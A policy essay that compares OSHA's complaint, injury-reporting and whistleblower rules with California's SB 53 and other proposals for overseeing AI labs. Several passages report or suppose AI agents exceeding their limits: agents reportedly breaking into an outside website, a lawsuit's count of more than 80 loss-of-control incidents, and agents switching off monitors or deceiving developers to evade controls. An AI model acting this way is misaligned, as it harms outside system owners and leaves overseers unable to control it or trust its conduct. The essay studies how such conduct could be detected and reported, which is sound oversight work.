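OSHA relies on other people to tell it where many hazards are. By its own count, it conducted 30,273 inspections in fiscal 2025, of which 13,962 were programmed and 16,311, or 54 percent, were unprogrammed. Workers' complaints prompted 6,664 of the unprogrammed inspections and referrals prompted 6,079. Another 909 followed a death or a major accident, and the remaining 2,659 included return visits on earlier cases. OSHA expects the unprogrammed share to reach 70 to 80 percent in fiscal 2027, which would make it more dependent on tips.

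An inspectorate with ten people inside each AI lab would need tips less often, but it would still need them to find rare failures that random checks miss and anything the company wanted to hide.

### From complaint to visit

Anyone who knows about a hazard can report it, according to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But only a current employee or an employee's representative can make what OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* calls a formal complaint. The complaint must be written and signed, and it must describe a violation or an imminent danger that could hurt workers. The representative can be a union, a lawyer, a spouse, a member of the clergy, or a nonprofit acting for a particular employee. A worker who complains through OSHA's website can sign by ticking a box.

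Signing a complaint gives the worker rights. OSHA will normally inspect if there are reasonable grounds to believe the complaint, and it aims to start within five working days if the hazard is serious. If OSHA decides not to inspect, it must explain why in writing, and the worker can ask for a review. OSHA will withhold the worker's name from the employer on request, whether or not the complaint is formal.

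OSHA will also normally visit without a signed complaint if the report alleges a serious hazard, concerns a danger covered by one of its emphasis programmes, or names an employer with a recent history of willful or repeated violations. Otherwise it opens an inquiry by phone and fax, as it does for minor complaints. OSHA encourages the employer to send photographs or measurements and to post OSHA's letter where employees can read it. It then tells the complainant how the employer answered. If an employee disputes the answer in a signed letter, the complaint becomes formal. If the employer doesn't answer, or gives an inadequate answer, OSHA schedules a visit.

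An inquiry requires few OSHA resources, but it relies on the employer to investigate itself. Much of its value comes from showing the employer's answer to the person who complained, who probably knows whether, for example, a missing machine guard has been replaced. OSHA handled 24,162 such cases by phone and fax in fiscal 2025, or between three and four for every complaint it inspected. OSHA's *2018 enforcement summary* lists 19,266, so the number has grown by about a quarter in seven years.

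Even when OSHA does visit, its manual requires the inspector to have probable cause before expanding the inspection beyond the violations alleged in the complaint. Under a similar rule at an AI lab, a complaint about one model might not let an inspector examine the next one, even if the same faulty monitoring system covered both.

Inspectors also don't always talk to the person who complained. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Better Address Complaints and Referrals for Increased Worker Safety* (2023) covers 100 randomly chosen cases from three OSHA regions. OSHA had interviewed the complainant in only 38 of the 76 cases that began with a complaint, and never more than once. OSHA had not inspected 30 of the sampled cases, and 11 of those met its criteria for an inspection but had no clear reason on file for the lack of one. OSHA could not find three of the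 files.

The auditors also found that 41 of the 65 inspections with interviews led to a citation or penalty, compared with none of the five without. They suggested that interviews might help inspectors find violations, which is plausible, but five cases are weak evidence, and OSHA said that in some of them the site had closed or no inspection had really taken place. OSHA generally disagreed with the recommendations and argued that its inspectors can judge whom to interview. Michigan and California leave less to the inspector's judgment. Michigan sets a minimum number of interviews based on how many employees the inspection affects, and California requires interviews with a representative number of employees and supervisors.

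California's rule is the better one for an AI inspectorate to copy. A lab inspector could easily spend a week reading logs and dashboards without asking the engineer who runs the system whether they are accurate.

### Do complaints come from the most dangerous workplaces?

Complaints lead inspectors to real hazards. According to a 2004 Government Accountability Office report, *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies*, OSHA found serious violations at half of the worksites it inspected after complaints. Most complaints are probably worth OSHA's time, but the figure doesn't show whether the worst workplaces produce the most complaints.

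In a 2005 article, *Why Complain?*, David Weil and Amanda Pyles found that violations of labor standards predict very little of the variation in how often workers complain, according to Grittner and Johnson (2020) in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers both the OSH Act and federal wage law, likewise shows that complaint rates differ widely between industries and that compliance explains only a small part of the difference.

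One reason workers don't complain, as Weil and Pyles pointed out, is that the person who complains takes all of the risk and gets only a share of the benefit. If OSHA makes the employer fix a ventilation system, everyone in the building breathes better air, but only the worker who complained risked being fired. Many workers also don't know how to complain or don't expect it to help.

Grittner and Johnson's own results are a little more favorable to complaints. They compared inspections prompted by complaints with those prompted by serious injuries in each county and industry, covering farming, construction and manufacturing. On average, places with more injuries one year had more complaints the next. But as the Hispanic share of the workforce rose, injuries went up and complaints went down.

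Grittner and Johnson tested whether fear of deportation deters workers from complaining by studying Secure Communities, a federal programme that required local police to share with immigration authorities the fingerprints of people they arrested. The programme reached different counties at different times between 2008 and 2013. Grittner and Johnson estimated that, compared with a workforce with no Hispanic workers, it cut complaints by at least 18 percent and raised injuries by at least 16 percent in an entirely Hispanic workforce. Neither effect appeared where workers had a union.

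OSHA has no role in immigration enforcement, but some workers had good reason to suspect that it did. In July 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials called construction workers at an air base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to a safety meeting and arrested those who were undocumented.

Comparing an all-Hispanic workforce with one that has no Hispanic workers makes the effect look larger than it would be at most workplaces. The study also counts only complaints that led to an inspection, so it misses those that OSHA handled by phone. The rise in injuries is still important because employers seem to have taken less care once they expected fewer complaints. Workers' silence can therefore make a workplace more dangerous as well as hide existing dangers.

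A recent survey suggests that workers rarely complain to the government. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, asked retail and food service workers about violations of wage and hour law, and 38 percent had experienced one. Of those, 26.5 percent complained to anyone, usually a manager, and 1.4 percent went to a state or federal agency. Out of 1,000 workers, about 380 had a violation to report and about five reported it to the government. These figures might not apply to safety, because workers may be quicker to report a danger to their lives than an unpaid hour.

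Union members were about eight times as likely as nonunion workers to complain to the government. *Enforcing OSHA* also found that unionized workplaces are more likely to get safety inspections. The pattern looks different in construction. ILEPI (2021), an Illinois policy institute, analyzed more than 37,000 OSHA inspections from 2019. Inspections at nonunion sites were more likely to start with a complaint, while those at union sites were more likely to start with a referral. Union sites also had 34 percent fewer violations per inspection. Perhaps union members can get a hazard fixed without calling OSHA. But these figures include only sites that OSHA inspected, so they don't show how often union and nonunion workers complain.

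### What employers report about themselves

Employers have eight hours to tell OSHA about a work-related death and 24 hours to report a work-related amputation, loss of an eye, or inpatient hospitalization. Outside certain low-hazard industries, employers with more than ten workers must also keep a log of injuries and post a summary at the workplace every year. Many have to send that summary to OSHA. Since 2024, larger employers in high-hazard industries have also had to send details of each case.

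Few employers can hide a death, because families, hospitals and the police all know about it. Severe injuries are easier to keep quiet. In the first year of the 24-hour rule, OSHA received more than 10,000 reports but thought employers might be failing to report half or more of severe injuries.

The annual reports are worse still. A September 2023 audit by the inspector general, covering 2016 to 2020, found that 59 percent of establishments failed to file them. He repeated the finding in January 2026, in a report that also said OSHA had "an incomplete view" of injuries and illnesses, as AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, noted, and again in November, according to Occupational Health & Safety. The numbers are old, so filing may have improved since. But the inspector general still counted unreliable data among the Labor Department's most serious problems, and he wasn't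 confident that OSHA had adequate controls over how its staff code inspections.

Even an employer that files on time can leave injuries out. The Government Accountability Office found that some companies pressed workers not to report injuries, according to Claims Journal (2009). Some health providers said they had been pressed to withhold treatment so that an injury would not have to be logged. OSHA audited employers' records in the most hazardous industries to catch such omissions, but its inspectors often didn't interview workers to check the records.

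OSHA uses injury records to decide where to inspect, so a company that records every injury is more likely to get a visit than one that records half of them. An AI regulator that planned its inspections by counting the incidents labs reported would give labs the same incentive to underreport.

### Who would notice inside a lab?

The imbalance that Weil and Pyles described is greater in a lab. An employee who reports a dangerous AI agent takes the risk of reporting, but the report will mostly protect strangers and may not benefit the employee at all.

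According to Kwon and Casper, before a regulator hears anything, an employee has to recognize a problem, understand that it matters under the law, and accept the risk to their career despite any legal protection. Many employees will not recognize the problem, because a model quietly working around a restriction can look like a model doing its job well. Kwon and Casper also note that tips and incident reports describe failures but not normal operation, so a regulator can't easily judge whether a reported event is unusual. Resident inspectors would largely solve this second problem.

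An internal system has no customers to report problems. The nearest substitute is the owner of an outside computer system that a lab's agents break into. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew about it for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers had made it public. Outsiders could detect this incident because the agents left traces on a public website. They would have no such traces to find if an agent spoiled a safety experiment or switched off a monitor inside the company.

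Lab employees are also probably more likely than most workers to report problems. They understand the technology, and many could find another job within weeks. Some joined a lab because they were worried about AI, and they talk to people at outside safety groups. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with one such group. Nobody outside the company has established what they shared or why, so the case is poor evidence of wrongdoing at OpenAI. But if the allegation is true, some lab employees will take a serious risk to get information out.

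How much this willingness helps depends on how many people know about a problem. Suppose each person who knows has a 1.4 percent chance of telling the government, as in the survey of retail and food workers. If 500 people know, someone will almost certainly report it. If only 20 know, the chance that anyone does is about 25 percent. If lab employees were eight times as willing to report, which is roughly the difference associated with a union, the chance of a report with 20 people knowing would rise to 91 percent.

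The calculation assumes that people decide independently, and colleagues on a small team usually don't. If the team's leader thinks a problem is minor, the others may agree. The real chance of a report is therefore probably lower, but the calculation still suggests that a lab could keep a problem from the government by restricting who knows about it. Stix and colleagues recommend, for good security reasons, limiting access to a lab's most capable models. A regulator could reduce the conflict between security and reporting by requiring that some people outside the project, such as the company's safety staff, always have access to its incident records.

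Under OSHA's rules, a lab's former employees and outside assessors could not file a formal complaint unless they represented someone who works there. A law for AI labs should let both groups file. It could also guarantee assessors the right to report to the state even when their contracts restrict publication. Transluce, for example, can't publish what it finds about OpenAI's internal-only models, but the public may not need to read such a finding if a regulator has it.

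### What labs must tell California

SB 53 requires two kinds of report that can cover internal use, one after an incident and one at regular intervals. This table compares their deadlines with OSHA's.

| What happened | Deadline | Who receives the report | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A worker died | 8 hours | OSHA | OSHA publishes case data |
| A worker lost a limb or an eye, or went into the hospital | 24 hours | OSHA | OSHA publishes case data |
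| A critical safety incident at an AI developer | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | The police or another suitable authority | No |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | No |

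New York will allow 72 hours for an ordinary critical safety incident. California's 15-day deadline is long when agents can do a lot of damage in an afternoon, but a company may need several days to work out what happened. OSHA's eight-hour deadline works because an employer has to report only that someone died, and can explain the cause later. California could ask for a short notice within a day and a fuller account within 15 days.

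The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the deadline. Under SB 53, stealing a model's weights, tampering with them, or losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

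A lab could therefore lose control of its agents many times without having to report it. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' conduct amounted to serious deception as the act describes it, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. OSHA's reporting rule also depends on an injury, and BP's refinery at Texas City showed that injury reports are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. The process safety standard for chemical plants is a better model, because it makes companies investigate near misses. The investigation reports stay in the company's files, but an OSHA inspector can ask to see them.

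SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services has to review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. Unlike OSHA, it doesn't have to explain a decision not to act.

The incident reports, like the summaries of internal risk, are exempt from public records requests. The office and the attorney general can share both with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The act also requires the office to produce an annual report, starting in January 2027, that combines and anonymizes information about incidents. California doesn't appear to have published any earlier figures, so the public doesn't know how many incidents labs have reported or whether every lab has filed its summaries.

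Some secrecy is justified, because an incident report might explain how to get past a company's defenses. But the state could publish the number of reports and the names of the companies that filed on time without giving away anything useful to an attacker. OSHA's experience suggests that someone should check whether companies are filing on time, since it took the inspector general to discover that most establishments weren't filing at all. Checking should be easier in California, which has about five possible filers, than it was for OSHA, which had millions.

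The state also has no way to check whether the summaries are true, but OSHA's inquiries offer an inexpensive partial remedy. California could require a lab to show each summary to the employees who worked on the assessment, and let them tell the state confidentially if it was wrong. The company would know that someone who had seen the evidence would read its account, and the state wouldn't need its own technical experts for this.

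### A complaint from public documents

The first public accusation under SB 53 came from outside the lab. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework calls for extra safeguards at that level, in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. That could violate SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

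OpenAI denied it, saying that the safeguards apply only when a model with high cyber risk can also work independently for long periods. It said it had concluded from tests and its internal experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

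OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but it is a bad sign for the law if a company can settle what its framework means in a document it publishes on the day of the release. An employer can't clarify an OSHA standard during an inspection. At a minimum, the state could require a developer to change the framework itself before relying on a new interpretation.

The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating. Prosecutors often respond this way, which protects companies from publicity over false accusations but leaves the complainant without an answer. A worker who signs an OSHA complaint, by contrast, will eventually get either an inspection or a letter explaining why there won't be one.

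The Midas Project had no inside source and didn't need one, because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report on the model. This method works only for released models. SB 53 doesn't require a safety report on a model that stays inside the company, so an outside group would have nothing to compare the framework with.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI gives the best available indication of how much outsiders miss. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If so, the public learned of at most a third of them.

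These are a plaintiff's figures, and no court has tested them. The two counts may also use different definitions, since a company and a prosecutor could easily disagree about what qualifies as losing control. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish any of them, and it required OpenAI to report them to the state only if they met the act's narrow definition.

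California's investigators got the larger number by asking OpenAI for it, after an attack that was already public. Companies usually disclose more when someone with legal power asks a direct question, and a resident inspector could have asked this one every month. The investigation also shows that OpenAI had records of incidents it hadn't disclosed, so its monitoring was catching far more than the public knew.

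OpenAI compiled the list of 80 itself, and it leaves out whatever the company failed to notice. Researchers who study workplace injuries have handled a similar problem by comparing two lists, such as employers' logs and insurance claims. An AI inspectorate could do the same with a lab's incident list and reports from outside organizations. Suppose outsiders reported 20 intrusions by a lab's agents, and 15 were already among the 80 incidents on the lab's list. The lab would seem to be detecting three-quarters of its incidents, which suggests a true total of about 107 (80 ÷ 0.75).

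The estimate would probably be too low, because the same conspicuous incidents are likely to appear on both lists. It would also be of little use for incidents that never left the lab, because outsiders have no list of those. Inspectors could estimate some of them with planted tests. For the rest, they would need an employee who had seen something and was willing to report it.

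## What protects employees who report a danger?

Section 11(c) of the OSH Act makes it illegal to fire or otherwise punish workers for complaining to OSHA, testifying in an OSHA case or using any other right the Act gives them. OSHA's rules extend this to workers who complain in good faith to their employer or to another agency that deals with workplace safety. The rules also protect a worker who refuses a task out of a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, if the employer won't fix the danger and there is no time to call an inspector. The Supreme Court upheld the rule on refusing work in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

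These rights are broad, but a worker has little power to enforce them. A fired worker has 30 days to complain to OSHA, which investigates. If OSHA thinks the employer broke the law, the Labor Department can sue in federal court for reinstatement and back pay. It has to show that the employer would not have fired the worker had the worker not reported the danger. If OSHA dismisses the case, the worker can ask the agency to review the decision but cannot sue under section 11(c). In *Taylor v. Brighton Corp.* (1980), a federal appeals court held that Congress had left these lawsuits to the Labor Department, and other courts have agreed.

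Employees have thirty days to file a retaliation complaint under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which is a short time for someone who has just lost a job and may not have heard of the provision. The Act requires OSHA to decide within 90 days, but the Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that whistleblower investigations were taking 279 days on average.

In ordinary years, OSHA dismisses about half of the section 11(c) cases it investigates. Settlements far outnumber findings in the worker's favor, and the Labor Department takes only a small number of cases to court. The pandemic put the system under unusual strain. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, counted 1,744 complaints of retaliation related to COVID-19 from the start of the pandemic to August 2020. OSHA had closed more than half without investigating, opened investigations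 into 348, and resolved 35. Many of the 348 investigations were still in progress, so the final results were probably somewhat better.

### Truck drivers get 180 days

OSHA also handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 other laws, most of them newer and stronger than section 11(c). One is the Surface Transportation Assistance Act, which covers truck drivers, mechanics and others whose work affects the safety of commercial vehicles. A driver who is fired for reporting bad brakes has 180 days to complain. The driver only has to show that the report contributed to the firing, and the company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the driver anyway. OSHA can order the company to take the driver back while the case continues. Either side can ask for a hearing before a judge, and if the Labor Department hasn't reached a final decision within 210 days,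 the driver can sue in federal court.

Under section 11(c), a warehouse worker at the same company who is punished for reporting a forklift with bad brakes has 30 days to file a complaint and cannot sue. There is no good reason for the difference. Congress wrote section 11(c) in 1970 and has never strengthened it to match the later laws.

State law partly makes up for this. California workers who report a workplace hazard have a year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, and they can also sue. In most states a worker can sue over a firing that violates public policy, but some courts have rejected such suits over safety complaints because section 11(c) already offers a remedy.

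### Does protection make workplaces safer?

American employers can normally fire a worker for any reason or none. Over several decades, state courts created exceptions that let workers sue over certain firings, including retaliatory ones. Because the courts acted at different times, *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) compares states that had just adopted an exception with states that hadn't. It found that workplace injuries fell where workers gained protection.

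States did not adopt these exceptions at random, so something else might have improved safety at the same time. But many of the court decisions had little to do with safety. Two leading California cases involved a union employee who refused to commit perjury and an oil company employee who refused to help fix prices. Protection should also make workers more willing to report injuries, which would make workplaces look more dangerous in data based on those reports. Any bias from this would make the estimate too small.

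The workers in this study could sue their employers themselves, so the study is stronger evidence for giving lab employees their own right to sue than for copying section 11(c).

### Who can report what under SB 53

California's SB 53 gives some lab employees that right to sue. It protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The employee can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The company can't retaliate or use a contract or policy to prevent the report.

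Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, the company must tell the person who made a report what it is doing in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report. Informing directors is probably the most useful requirement, because a board that knows about a danger takes on some responsibility for it.

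In court, the burden of proof is the same as under the trucking law. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees, and a judge can grant a temporary injunction before trial. An injunction could matter more to a safety researcher than to most workers, because a lab's models change quickly.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticizes SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk meets the act's definition of catastrophic. That is true of reports of danger, but the act also protects reports that the company has broken the act, however small the likely harm. For example, if a lab's framework promised to monitor every agent and an engineer responsible for risk found that the lab was monitoring only half, the engineer could report the broken promise without estimating how many people might die.

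The larger weakness is the definition of a covered employee. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster might be the first to notice an agent switching off its monitor, but may have no responsibility for risk and so not be covered. The act also excludes contractors and the staff of outside evaluators such as METR. An earlier California bill, SB 1047 of 2024, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk, but the governor vetoed it.

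Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code still protects lab employees outside the definition, because it covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. The cluster engineer could therefore report a violation of SB 53 with almost the same protection as a colleague on the safety team, but could not safely report a danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 also covers reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 leaves off its list of protected recipients even though the agency collects the labs' incident reports.

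New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision of its own, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law is in some ways better than California's protections. It protects all employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom | Can they sue? |
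| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSH Act, section 11(c) | Private-sector employees | Dangers to workers | OSHA, other safety agencies, the employer | No |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risk; violations of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Yes |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Yes |
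| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to the public | Government bodies, including legislatures; supervisors | Yes |

In October 2026 former lab researchers, including Jacob Coxon, testified to the New York City Council about the risk of losing control of AI (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). New York's law counts an elected city council as a public body, so someone working at a lab in New York could give such testimony with legal protection. In California, SB 53 would not protect a current employee who did the same. The act doesn't settle whether Congress counts as a "federal authority." William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that AI insiders urgently needed better protection.

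### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Like New York's law, the bill would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it adds dangers to national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider this standard the bill's main strength, because many of the most serious AI risks aren't illegal yet. They point out that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts haven't interpreted it to require a catastrophe.

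The bill would also let employees take their cases to federal court and stop companies from forcing them into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. That version would also cover contractors. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. None of these had become law by late August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen them. If Congress doesn't pass Grassley's bill before its session ends in early January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it.

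The bill offers double back pay, which could be worth less to an AI researcher than to a warehouse worker. Suppose a lab fires a researcher with a salary of $400,000, and a competitor hires that person six weeks later. The researcher loses about $46,000 in salary, which the bill would double to $92,000, but might also lose millions of dollars in shares that the lab had promised and not yet handed over. A law for AI labs should make clear that courts can restore those shares.

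In the best-known AI whistleblowing case, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Refusing put his shares at risk, which made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth (AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers). The press estimated that the shares were worth $1.7 million to $2 million. The agreement also barred people from disclosing that it existed, so almost nobody outside the company knew about it. By one estimate, more than 500 people may have signed one.

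After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. Publicity worked quickly, but only because one person was prepared to lose most of his savings. SB 53 would now stop a company from using such an agreement to block a covered employee's report to the attorney general, but it might not stop a company from paying people to keep quiet in public.

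Companies' own policies have improved since then, though unevenly. According to AIWI, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy as of January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees can go to government agencies. AIWI worries mainly that the promise may not be legally binding and that the people who handle reports may not be separate enough from the company's lawyers and executives. Anthropic was the only company to get full marks in the AI Safety Index, an outside scorecard, for stating explicitly that confidentiality agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing, while Meta and xAI scored zero.

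### Three firings at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR's investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

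OpenAI first accused the three safety researchers it fired of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. On October 9 it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It has not published details of what it believes each researcher did.

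The three published their own account on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Each responded to a different accusation.

Korbak said in a social media post that OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

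The company had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad behavior. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

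The letter also denies that any of them leaked information for a September 1 article in The Information, a technology news site, about whether OpenAI could still monitor its newest model. A leak investigation might explain how three unrelated accusations came up at once, because a company searching many employees' messages for the source could find other breaches along the way. But a company that wanted to get rid of troublesome employees could run the same search to look for breaches. OpenAI's statements are too vague for an outsider to tell which happened.

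Either way, the firings may discourage other employees from raising concerns. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Twenty House Democrats later wrote to Sam Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

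### Would the law have protected them?

Section 11(c) almost certainly would not have protected an OpenAI employee who took concerns about the company's agents to METR. OSHA's rules limit it to complaints about workplace conditions, as distinct from general public safety, and nobody has suggested that the agents endangered OpenAI's staff. METR's status as a private group might have been less of an obstacle. A federal court in Kansas held in 1982 that section 11(c) protected an employee who took a safety complaint to the press, and an evaluator the employer itself had invited in seems a more reasonable choice than a reporter.

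SB 53 has the opposite problem. It covers the right kind of danger, and all three probably qualified as covered employees, but METR isn't on its list of people they could tell. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him only for how he talked to METR. If that's true, SB 53 didn't make the firing illegal. His legal case would be stronger if he claimed that OpenAI had punished him for warning his managers.

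Balesni's discussions with board members and executives are more promising, because the act protects reports to a person with authority over the employee. He would still need to show that he had reported a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, not just done routine work on the subject. If he could also show that this report contributed to his firing, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for mishandling information. That would force the company to produce the evidence it has kept private. The letter doesn't identify any such report by Wang, so her position is harder to judge.

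None of the three appears to have announced a legal claim by early December 2026. The deadline under section 11(c) passed around the end of October, but California law allows much more time to file a claim. A complaint to a government agency could also have stayed confidential.

All of them would have had a stronger case if they had gone to the attorney general, whose office had been investigating OpenAI since September. But going to a prosecutor is a serious step for someone who thinks the company is mostly trying to do the right thing. An evaluator that already works with the company, such as METR, is easier to approach and more likely to understand the problem. Whistleblower law, however, generally covers reports to the government and to managers, not to outside evaluators, and Grassley's bill probably wouldn't protect a report to METR either.

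Legislators could extend the protection to employees who share information with approved outside evaluators. Evaluators would need to meet security standards and keep what they learned confidential, and the protection would cover only information relevant to safety. Without this change, a lab could invite evaluators in and then fire the employees who were most open with them.

### What a lab can fairly keep secret

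OpenAI has good reasons to control what its employees share, even with an evaluator it trusts. Attackers or competitors could get hold of the information. Companies also negotiate what an evaluator may see, and those terms mean little if each employee can decide to share more. Executives' email contains other people's private business, and a company would normally be right to fire someone who read it on purpose.

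If labs can't rely on employees to follow confidentiality rules, they will probably give fewer people access to sensitive information. A safety team that can't see the newest model can't find its faults, so weak confidentiality could make a lab more dangerous as well as less profitable.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already offers a compromise. An employee can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, and the company can't win damages for it. The immunity doesn't cover sharing the secret with a journalist, a competitor or a friend at a safety group. This boundary is sensible as long as employees can report to a government official who understands the secret. California has lawyers who could take the report, but no AI inspectors who could quickly judge whether it was true.

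In their letter, Korbak and colleagues make a more modest request than a new legal right. They want OpenAI to state clearly how its employees may work with outside safety groups. Written rules would also protect the company, because it could point to the specific rule someone had broken. For an evaluator inside the lab, the rules could be as simple as a list of subjects staff may discuss freely and a named person who can approve anything else within a day.

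An inspectorate could also investigate disputed firings without making company secrets or personnel files public. Rules could require a lab to notify the inspectorate whenever it dismissed someone with safety duties, and to give its reasons and evidence. An inspector could then read the file, talk to the dismissed employee, and check whether the lab had fired others for the same breach.

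## Can a general duty cover dangers that no specific rule names?

Even if an employee reports a danger and an inspector confirms it, the company has to fix it only if some law requires it to. Specific rules will miss many dangers in a field that changes as quickly as AI. OSHA handles dangers that its own standards miss with the general duty clause, which it has used against Amazon over lifting and against a theme park over killer whales. But OSHA has to prove more under the clause than when it cites a violation of a specific standard, and it has lost cases even after a worker died.

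### What OSHA has to prove

The general duty clause requires each employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards that are causing or are likely to cause" serious physical harm or death to its employees. The duty applies only where no standard does, as a federal appeals court noted in *Anning-Johnson Co. v. U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Review Com'n*.

In 1973 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that employers have to prevent only preventable hazards. It rejected a literal reading of the word "free" that would make them liable for every serious accident. According to Quimbee's *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, a foreman was riding on the running board of a front-end loader when its engine stalled on a dirt ramp. He jumped off, and the loader toppled onto him and killed him. The company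 had a policy against such rides. The court set aside the citation because OSHA has to show how an employer could have prevented a hazard, and it hadn't shown what the company should have done to enforce its policy better.

The same court's later decision about the killer whales, the D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Thomas E. Perez* (2014), sets out the modern test. OSHA must prove that:

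1. an activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee;
2. the employer or its industry recognized the hazard;
3. the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or did cause it;
4. a feasible way existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

Whether a hazard is recognized depends first on what the employer actually knew. If the employer didn't know of the hazard, it depends on what the industry knew, according to *Southern Ohio Building Systems Inc v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*. This test can produce odd results, as when the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission rejected a citation over employees who worked about 125 feet above the ground without safety belts. OSHA hadn't shown that either the employer or its industry considered the practice hazardous.

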